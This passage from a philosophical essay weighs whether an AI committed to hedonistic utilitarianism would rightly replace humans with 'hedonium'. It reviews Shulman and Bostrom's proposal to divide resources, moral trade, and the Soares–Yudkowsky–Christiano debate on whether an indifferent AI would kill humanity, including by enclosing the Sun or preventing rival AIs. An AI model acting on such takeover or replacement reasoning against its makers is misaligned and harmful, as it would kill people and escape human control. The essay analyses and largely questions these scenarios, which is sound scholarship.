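- **Policy C** gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that, on the total view, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, C may be at least 90% as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is now. Reducing the chances of both A and B to make C more likely therefore seems attractive before anyone knows who will prevail. Hong's square-root formula gave humanity a similar share, but Shulman and Bostrom present theirs as a compromise between views rather than as the best outcome on any one of them.

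With 20 billion galaxies to divide, 0.01% is two million galaxies, or one for every 4,000 people alive today. C is far more generous than Bostrom's original preserve, and gives up two million times as much hedonium. If the loss of 10⁴⁵ happy beings appals Haggstrom, C should appal him more, since by his figures it would mean the loss of 2 × 10⁵¹.

The 90% figure is a guess, but we can see what sort of human preferences would support it. Suppose human welfare is zero with the sunlight that now reaches the Earth, and rises by one point each time our resources grow tenfold. The Sun emits about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives. Suppose also that each galaxy has 100 billion stars like the Sun.

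| What humans get | Share of all resources | Points | Percentage of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 billion galaxies | everything | 30.6 | 100% |
| Two million galaxies | 0.01% | 26.6 | 87% |
| The Milky Way | 1 in 20 billion | 20.3 | 66% |
| All the Sun's light | 1 in 2 × 10²¹ | 9.3 | 30% |
| The sunlight reaching the Earth | 1 in 4 × 10³⁰ | 0 | 0% |

Policy C gives humans 87% of the most they could have, close to Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. Reserving only the Milky Way gives them two-thirds, and a hedonist loses just a two-millionth of what they would lose under C. But the result depends on humans caring less and less about additional resources. For someone who wants as many happy descendants as possible, 0.01% of the universe is only 0.01% as good as all of it.

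### Who would agree to the division

An AI that accepted all six premises and had full control of the universe would have no reason to choose C. Shulman and Bostrom say that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian should transfer everything to them and let humanity perish as soon as we are no longer useful.

The people who build the AI could decide the matter in advance by telling it to do what is morally right everywhere except in the Milky Way, or in whatever share of the universe they chose. Bostrom's preserve would be created this way. It depends on the designers' preferences, and Haggstrom directs his objection at them. If they accepted the theory, they would be asking for something they believed to be wrong.

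Another reason to reserve a share is to hedge against moral error. Shulman and Bostrom note that moral uncertainty might favour either of two policies, depending on how one handles it. One is to spend everything on super-beneficiaries, even if this is unlikely to be the best use of resources. The other is to set some resources aside for existing humans, even if using everything for super-beneficiaries would probably be better. They find the second more plausible.

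How much an AI should set aside for humanity depends on how much is at stake under each moral view. Suppose it is 90% confident in the total view and 10% confident in a view on which humanity's survival is worth as much as one galaxy of hedonium. If we ignore the welfare of the humans living there, sparing the Milky Way has an expected loss of 0.9 galaxies of hedonium and an expected gain equivalent to 0.1, so the AI should convert it. Sparing only the solar system loses about a hundred-billionth as much for the same gain, so the AI should spare it. Hedging may therefore save humanity while giving it far less than 0.01% of the universe. But hedging wouldn't protect humanity if, as premise 6 supposes, the AI already knows that total hedonistic utilitarianism is true.

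Bargaining power is a stronger reason for hedonists to reserve a share for humanity. Suppose a group of hedonists has a 50% chance of gaining control of the future if everyone else opposes them, and that promising humans 0.01% of the universe would raise this to 51%. Their expected share then rises from 50% to about 50.995%. The promise is worth making if it raises their chance above about 50.005%. A hedonist who can't be sure of winning should therefore be eager to make such a promise, for purely hedonistic reasons.

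Shulman and Bostrom also mention moral pluralism, the idea that a fair arrangement might reflect the many different moral views people hold. This could persuade a government or an international body to choose C, but it would not by itself persuade a hedonist, who regards the other views as mistakes.

### When different values make trade possible

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the same series as Moorhouse and MacAskill's, examines how people with different moral views might divide the universe. It calls an exchange "moral trade" when at least one side is trying to make the world better. For example, suppose Annie cares mostly about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle in return for Annie no longer littering, both will think the world has improved.

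In Forethought's largest example, most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group holds total utilitarianism. The majority gets the Milky Way and the utilitarians get every other galaxy, so each side has nearly the best future it could want. The utilitarians might achieve this even if they started with very few resources, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies and could trade them for little in return, such as resources closer to home.

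Trade can produce large gains when the parties value different places or natural resources. It can also work when one side wants results soon and the other doesn't mind waiting, or when they differ in their attitudes to risk. Sometimes both sides can use the same resources. A hedonist who wants bliss and a perfectionist who wants wisdom might agree to create minds that are both very happy and very wise. If such minds give each side 80% of the value it could get by using the same resources only for its own goal, both will prefer this to dividing the galaxies equally.

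If both views are linear, however, Forethought expects trade to achieve much less. Each side wants every galaxy, so any galaxy one side gains is a loss to the other. Creating minds that satisfy both views would help only if it took little away from either goal. But the most efficient way of producing bliss may leave little or no room for wisdom, and vice versa. Groups with similar values can find it especially hard to trade. Two people who want the universe to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

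People could want a larger preserve as they get richer. Most people today would struggle to name anything they want from a second galaxy. But Forethought points out that very rich people may turn to desires that are harder to satisfy, such as owning galaxies as collector's items or having as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. People who bargain while they are still poor might happily settle for goods they can soon get enough of, but if they wait until they have those goods, they may demand a far larger share. A hedonist should therefore offer humans a preserve early.

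Threats could destroy the gains from trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Even if she never carries out the threat, Bob is worse off than he would have been without her. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, the harm from carrying out a few threats could outweigh most of the good in the universe.

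Trade also requires people with different views to have something to trade. If a few people or a single AI controls everything, many views will have nobody to bargain for them. Majority rule can also fail, because a human majority that saw no value in hedonium might ban it. Superintelligent advisers could draw up unbreakable contracts and find deals that humans would miss, but they would help only parties who still have something the others want.

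### The dispute over a sliver of sunlight

AI researchers have similarly debated whether a superintelligence with no moral aims would leave us alone, given how little of the universe we need. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humanity would kill us. It could burn living matter for energy, which might let it expand sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise recede out of range. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. It would also have reason to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence.

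Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the size of the solar system would not protect the Earth. An AI that built a structure around the Sun would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output to leave a gap that kept the Earth lit. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but would not necessarily hand over.

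Yudkowsky also argues that the gains from trade don't guarantee that humans could buy the sunlight. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, one country needs 26 hours of work to make the hot dogs and buns it wants, and the other needs 50. If each does more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need 25 and 45. But this calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't imply that humans can use the Earth's sunlight to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could. Similarly, when cars replaced horses, the work many horses could do became worth less than their feed.

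In the comments on Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, but he put the chance at about 50% rather than near certainty. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by a month. With so little at stake for the AI, a very slight preference for or against our survival would decide whether it spared us. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on all sorts of minor causes. An AI with a messy collection of goals might well have one that favoured us. In his view, we have more to fear from AIs fighting one another, from a weak AI that has to kill people to win, or from an AI that wants something incompatible with our survival.

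Shulman largely agreed with Christiano and added that an AI could, using few resources, assign several superintelligent guards to each human to prevent us from building a rival. Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that didn't care about us at all. He thinks that getting an advanced AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also suspects that an AI that cared a little about something like humans would build an improved imitation of us instead of keeping us.

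The two sides mostly disagree about whether the AI would have even a slight preference for humans to survive. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on something he wanted, and Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for us might kill us for a tiny gain. If the AI does have that preference, there is good reason for optimism, because sparing us would take few of its resources.

An AI that follows total hedonistic utilitarianism already cares about us, in that it counts every pleasure we feel, but it cares just as much about any pleasure that our sunlight could produce elsewhere. It would want to build Soares's improved imitation. An AI with messy goals might spare us out of a stray fondness for humans, but a perfectly moral one would have to ignore that fondness as a bias, since acting on it would make the outcome worse.

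Reserving a share of the universe for humanity may be technically easier if the AI is built to do what is right. Soares doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI care about humans at all. Bostrom's scenario assumes that engineers can already give an AI a goal as complicated as doing what is right, so they could presumably add an exception for the Milky Way, though they would still have to decide whether to do so.

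### Whether the bargain would last

Once the hedonists in the earlier example have won, keeping their promise means giving up two million galaxies and no longer improves their chances of winning. If humans can foresee this, they have little reason to help. The hedonists therefore benefit if they can make a promise they can't break, perhaps through the unbreakable contracts that Forethought imagines. Such a contract would have to bind the AI as well as its makers, even if the AI later became certain that breaking it was right.

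Shulman and Bostrom think the bargain would be harder to keep than to design. Suppose digital minds multiply until most have barely enough resources to keep running. By Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical figures, the energy that keeps one human alive could support 120 of those minds. To the minds outside, two million galaxies of comfortable humans would look like an enormous store of food in a famine. They would have had no say in the division, because their creators would have agreed to it before they existed.

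We can't dismiss the digital minds' complaint by pointing out that they are software. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. An uploaded human outside the preserve would then matter as much as a biological human inside it. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people have often used claims of special privilege for their own kind to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Someone might argue that we owe more to members of our own community, but that community could include the digital minds we work with every day and exclude human strangers.

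Shulman and Bostrom defend the bargain by observing that societies already protect minorities who are expensive to support. Their examples are the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The comparison is reasonable if everyone else is well off, as most super-beneficiaries might be under policy C, but it is much weaker in a famine, because few people think a king should keep his palaces while his subjects starve.

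Shulman and Bostrom's limits on copying and voting would therefore help protect the preserve by preventing the famine and making it harder for a new majority to abolish the preserve by law. But someone would have to enforce these limits, and humans might be too weak and slow to do it.

Shulman and Bostrom's main proposal is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and who design their successors to want the same. Each generation would have to pass on this wish very reliably. If each had a 99.9% chance of doing so, the wish would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand generations. A preserve meant to last for billions of years would need much better odds, or minds that rarely replaced themselves.

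Designing minds to consent may be objectionable in itself, but Shulman and Bostrom see two differences from genetically engineering a child's dispositions. Parents can leave a child's genes at an obvious default, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good results. And an engineered child might have hidden desires that conflict with the ones the parents chose, while programmers might be able to add respect for humans lightly enough to avoid inner conflict. These points make the design seem less cruel, but the resulting consent is still not good evidence that the bargain is fair, because the same programmers could have created minds that were equally happy to give humans nothing.

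## Accepting the conclusion or rejecting the theory

Suppose that hedonium is possible and yields more welfare per unit of resources than humans do. If total hedonistic utilitarianism is true, an AI that can replace us ought to do it. From this conditional, someone who believes the theory can conclude that we should accept replacement, while someone who is sure that replacement would be monstrous can conclude that the theory is false. Both arguments are valid. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong leave their readers a similar choice about insects.

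If the theory implies that replacement is right, the theory can't be more probable than the claim that replacement is right. A woman who is 95% sure that replacement would be wrong can therefore give the theory at most a 5% chance. The theory combines three claims: hedonism, the total view and the duty to do what is best. The chances she gives to each being false must add up to at least 95%, so she has to put at least one of the three claims at about 68% or lower, though she needn't know which one is mistaken. A man who is 60% sure of the theory has to give replacement at least a 60% chance of being right, however much it horrifies him.

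### People who welcome hedonium

In online discussions of effective altruism, some utilitarians endorse a hedonium shockwave as the best thing intelligent life could bring about. They reason that so much pleasure is at stake that even a slight increase in the chance of producing it outweighs almost any other cause. One version of the proposal would convert only lifeless matter and leave alone every solar system that contains life. This would make the idea less frightening and let art and culture continue in those systems, in case something besides pleasure matters.

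The exemption is a sensible hedge against the theory being wrong, but the theory itself rules it out, along with Bostrom's preserve. Anyone who offers this hedge already has some doubt about the theory. To accept the whole conclusion, we would need a reason to trust the theory more than our horror at being replaced.

### Whether evolution explains our resistance

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found it equally rational to pursue your own good and to follow universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. He never found a way to decide between the two. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that an appeal to evolution can settle the matter in favour of benevolence.

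De Lazari-Radek and Singer make a "debunking" argument, which undermines a belief by showing that we would probably hold it whether or not it was true. Natural selection favoured creatures that looked after themselves, their relatives and those who would help them in return, and would have done so whatever morality requires. It would not have favoured making sacrifices for strangers who could never reciprocate. If we still find universal benevolence convincing, they think we probably grasp it through reason.

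Replying to critics in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) concede that evolution doesn't select for pure selfishness. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he wouldn't lay down his life for one brother but would for two brothers or eight cousins, who together would carry as many of his genes as he did. Still, they say that evolution would produce beings with a strong desire to survive, and that looking after yourself usually helps your genes, while helping strangers seldom does. They call the argument persuasive but not decisive.

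Singer and de Lazari-Radek apply it to Parfit's example of a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live longer. Parfit thinks you have only a weak moral reason to save the stranger, because the outcome would be only slightly better, and a strong self-interested reason to save yourself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that the stranger has an even stronger interest in your saving her. They argue that your own reason looks stronger only from your point of view, and that evolution explains why you find that point of view so compelling.

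If we put a happier digital mind in the stranger's place, the same reasoning suggests that we should give way to it. But the stranger already exists and will die if we don't save her, whereas a mind that is never made loses nothing. Universal benevolence requires us to weigh everyone's good equally, but it doesn't settle whether we should create more beings. Someone who holds the prior existence view can be just as impartial as someone who holds the total view. The argument is therefore stronger as a case against favouring ourselves than as a case for the total view.

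Debunking most obviously applies to our attachment to our own survival, but our resistance may have other sources. Suppose an AI reached a distant planet of contented, intelligent aliens and turned them into hedonium. Many people would presumably still object, even though we share no genes with the aliens and could never trade with them. Evolution might explain this too, by giving us a general aversion to killing that we extend beyond our own group. That explanation is more speculative than the one for why we want to live.

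Philosophers also disagree about whether benevolence is less vulnerable to evolutionary debunking than self-interest. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that rational benevolence is open to debunking too. Crisp (2025) finds utilitarian reasons more stable than egoistic ones once we examine evolution and our assumptions about personal identity.

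### What the same argument does to pleasure

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants that benevolence survives evolutionary debunking but argues that this would not help a hedonist. Universal benevolence has no content without an account of what is good for individuals, and the belief that pain is bad is about the easiest moral belief to explain by evolution. He quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who asks us to imagine a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones and to consider how few descendants it would leave.

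If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, we should give up the belief that suffering is bad along with our partiality. The remaining accounts of a good life might be those with little connection to survival, such as ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths or celibate communion with God. An AI that gave up every belief humans owe to evolution might fill the galaxies with beings who live this way.

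De Lazari-Radek and Singer had replied that if evolution explains every theory of well-being equally well, no theory gains an advantage, and we can go back to our other reasons for choosing among them. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great. When they learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great, rather than resume the disagreement.

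A hedonist could say that the belief that pain is bad also survives careful reflection, whatever first caused it. But many people say the same about giving priority to their own children. A hedonist could instead deny that moral truth is independent of our attitudes. Evolution then doesn't discredit our moral beliefs, because it shaped the attitudes on which moral truth depends. But those attitudes include most people's hostility to utilitarianism. Kahane expects that many people would rather accept that pain is bad and strict impartiality is not required than that impartiality is required and we have no reason to think pain is bad.

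None of this shows that hedonistic utilitarianism is false, because a belief can be true even if debunking removes someone's justification for it. Kahane's objection means only that a hedonist can't use evolution to dismiss our wish to survive without first explaining why evolution doesn't also undermine the belief that pleasure is valuable.

### Whether introspection rescues pleasure

Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, offers such an explanation, starting from moral disagreement. When people disagree about an objective moral question, at least one of them is wrong, and people have disagreed about slavery, sex, the treatment of animals and even genocide. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. In the poem, this is a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Sinhababu argues that so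 much disagreement entails widespread error, so the processes that produce most of our moral beliefs must be unreliable. He concludes that we should give up any moral belief that doesn't come from a reliable process.

Sinhababu thinks we have only one reliable source of moral beliefs to start from, which is looking inward at what an experience is like. Just as you can notice that your experience is bright when you look at a lemon, you can notice that your experience is good when you feel pleasure. Evolution shaped this ability too, but it favoured accuracy, because creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed few useful beliefs about their surroundings. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he compares the ability to Galileo's telescope. People had reason to trust what the telescope showed them near Jupiter because it was reliable about distant things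 on Earth.

Introspection detects only experiences, so we can't learn from it that knowledge is good in itself or that an act is wrong. Sinhababu concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. If he is right, critics of hedonium lose nearly everything they rely on, including the belief that killing is wrong in itself. He allows that a rule against killing could coherently take priority over producing the best results, but he thinks we have no evidence for such a rule.

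An obvious objection is that knowing what pain is like may differ from knowing that it is bad. Kahane draws this distinction and points out that evolution could explain why we move from the first to the second. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related problem for people who think value is a further property, distinct from pleasure and outside the natural world. He argues that even direct acquaintance with pleasure doesn't give us access to such a property.

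Sinhababu avoids Carlsmith's problem by holding that goodness is pleasure, just as water is H₂O. But then he has to show that the feeling we find by introspection is what we mean by goodness. He argues that good things are those that should please every possible being with moral feelings, where "should" means that their pleasure would represent the thing accurately. Beings differ in what pleases them, but he argues that everyone's pleasure would accurately represent pleasure itself, because a feeling can represent something by resembling it, as your sadness represents a friend's sadness when you empathise with her. This account is much easier to doubt than the claim that toothache is bad. A father's delight at his daughter's recovery seems appropriate because she is well, whether or not it resembles anything she feels.

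The argument also needs something besides introspection to reach the total view. You can't find out by examining your own pleasure whether two people's pleasures add up to something better than one. Sinhababu treats it as a truth about the concept of goodness that including more goodness makes a state of affairs better in at least one respect. Defenders of the average view would deny that more pleasure always makes the world better overall, and they don't seem to misunderstand the word "good".

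### Why the verdict could be firmer than the theory

People often reject a moral theory because it gives the wrong answer in a particular case, just as scientists reject a theory that makes a false prediction. The experience machine and the choice between Haydn and the oyster are such cases, but they require us to judge very strange lives. Replacement only requires us to judge whether someone may kill eight billion people who want to live because their atoms could be used to make happier minds. Many people are more certain that this would be wrong than they are of any general claim about how welfare adds up.

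Utilitarians can't easily dismiss such certainty as mere intuition. Kahane expects that de Lazari-Radek and Singer would reject a theory on which suffering isn't bad, even if reasoning free of evolutionary influence led to it. Their only plausible ground, he thinks, would be their conviction that suffering must be bad, and Singer has spent his career criticising appeals of this sort. Critics of hedonium can ask why, if a strong conviction may defeat an argument that suffering isn't bad, it may not also defeat an argument for ending everyone's life.

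A defender of the theory can reply that confident moral convictions have a terrible record, as the hanging of the servant women illustrates. But in that case and in the history of genocide, people mostly erred by thinking it acceptable to kill, which gives us little reason to trust a new argument for killing everyone. The defender might instead say that people kept refusing to count the welfare of outsiders, and that digital minds are the latest outsiders. That is a good reason to care about digital minds once they exist, but a weaker reason to create them at our expense, since the outsiders whom people wronged in the past were already alive.

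### Whose side we are on

Bernard Williams, in his essay "The Human Prejudice", defends loyalty to humans without relying on a mistake in the theory. He imagines that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens take charge of the Earth. After getting to know us well, they conclude that we can't be reformed and that this part of the universe would be better without us. Williams thinks the relevant question for us is which side we are on. In his view, the universe has no point of view from which humans matter more or less than anything else. He holds that we value things from within human life, so our loyalty to other humans doesn't need a justification from outside it.

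Someone who follows Williams can resist the AI without deciding whether its calculations are correct. This differs from treating replacement as a counterexample, which is meant to show that the theory is false. This resistance is closer to Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way for humanity even if morality forbids it.

Singer answered that people also ask Williams's question, "Which side are you on?", in wars and in racial or religious conflicts, to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. He thinks we should reply that we are on the side that does what is right. Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing our species. But if it were true, he says, we should resist the instinct to stand by our species just as we should resist the instinct to stand by our tribe.

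Singer's answer is convincing against anyone who thinks that loyalty makes an act right, since slaveholders could have appealed to loyalty too. But it works only if we can tell which side is doing what is right, and people disagree about that in the case of hedonium. Williams's position is also easier to defend when humans are only protecting themselves. A woman who fights off someone trying to take her organs for five patients needn't believe that her life is worth more than theirs.

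Loyalty to humanity can at most guide the people who build an AI. A machine whose only goal is to do what is right would have no loyalty to humanity, so its makers would have to answer Williams's question, "Which side are you on?", before they switched it on.

### Whether a superintelligence would reach this theory

Bostrom compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, meaning that they can barely do philosophy at all. If he is right, a superintelligence's moral conclusions might deserve more trust than our horror at them, but those conclusions might not include hedonistic utilitarianism.

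Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* doubts that people with superintelligent advisers would come to agree on the correct moral view and act on it. Present agreement is a poor guide to future agreement. Hedonists and people who value the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure diseases, because good health serves both goals. But as technology lets each side pursue its own goal more precisely, a hedonist's ideal life might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. The essay compares this to people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

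Two convinced hedonistic utilitarians might still disagree about what to build. They would have to settle what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain or other structure produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. The range of possible experiences may be vast and include some that no human could have without becoming a different person. Two AIs that accept the same theory might fill their galaxies with different experiences, one with something like musical rapture and the other with something like the warmth of being loved, and each could consider the other's hedonium a poor use of matter.

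If there is no objective moral truth, nothing outside the two AIs determines which of them has chosen the better experience. Forethought thinks preferences that all humans share are very unlikely to settle the matter, because two people would have to favor the same experience out of an astronomical number of possibilities. People also differ in how they would like to improve their own values, such as how much weight to give a simple theory when it conflicts with their intuitions. An AI that refined most people's values in the ways they would choose would therefore have no particular reason to arrive at hedonium. One that refined a committed hedonist's values might arrive there, but it would be carrying out that person's ideals rather than discovering what morality requires of everyone.

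If there is an objective moral truth, very different minds might come to agree on it, either because the arguments for it are better or because good experiences incline whoever has them to believe that they are good, much as Sinhababu supposes. Forethought thinks agreement is more likely in this case but far from guaranteed, and that the truth would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. People might then refuse to act on it. They might prefer not to find out what is right if believing that something is right always brings some motivation to do it. Otherwise, they might find out and carry on as before. Forethought remarks that even if hedonism is true, people might prefer, "perhaps reasonably", not to turn themselves into machines for generating pleasure.

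An AI designed to do whatever is right wouldn't have this reluctance. The fear of hedonium is therefore most serious if there is an objective moral truth, because the AI could discover it and would act on it where humans would not. The fear also depends on that truth being hedonistic utilitarianism.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, is more optimistic that an AI would reason its way to ethics. Nobody can specify a complex goal completely in advance. Even an AI that maximises paperclips has to decide whether staples count, or whether clips only 20 nanometres long do. Petersen argues that a superintelligence would have to work out its own goals by making its beliefs and aims fit together. Given certain beliefs it is bound to have, he argues, this would be enough to make it behave ethically. He notes the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent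 Caligula could aim to maximise suffering.

A perfectly coherent hedonist seems possible, and so does a coherent AI that would never kill anyone. An AI that began with ordinary people's moral beliefs would have both a concern for everyone's welfare and a conviction that killing everyone is wrong. To be coherent, it would have to revise something, but it could either accept replacement or reject the theory.

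### Acting without knowing which reading is right

Someone unsure which moral theory is true might multiply each theory's probability by what is at stake if it is true. The stakes can be equally large under different theories. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, converting the galaxies into hedonium would create so much value that even a 1% chance of the theory being true could seem decisive. But if varied lives of love and discovery are what matter, the same conversion might waste nearly all the galaxies' value. When the stakes are comparable, the decision depends on how probable each theory is.

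The choice between acting now and waiting is easier, because humanity could make hedonium later but could not reverse its own replacement. Suppose a thousand years of further thought would lose a millionth of the attainable pleasure but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing a kind of hedonium twice as good. The expected gain would be a thousandth of the attainable pleasure, a thousand times the loss. Even a convinced hedonist therefore has reason to wait, unless the delay makes it likely that nobody will ever build hedonium. MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection" of this kind, in which humanity would secure its survival and think carefully before doing anything irreversible.

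Even after waiting, we would still have to decide how to respond if an AI endorsed replacement. Its verdict might be evidence that replacement is right, or that the AI had started from a false premise. Agreement among several AIs would help only if they had reached it independently, since systems that learned from the same texts could share the same mistake. Agreement among humans, aliens and AIs with very different starting points would be stronger evidence, because an objective truth would explain it better than a shared history would. Someone who sides with Williams could accept even that evidence and still refuse to be replaced.
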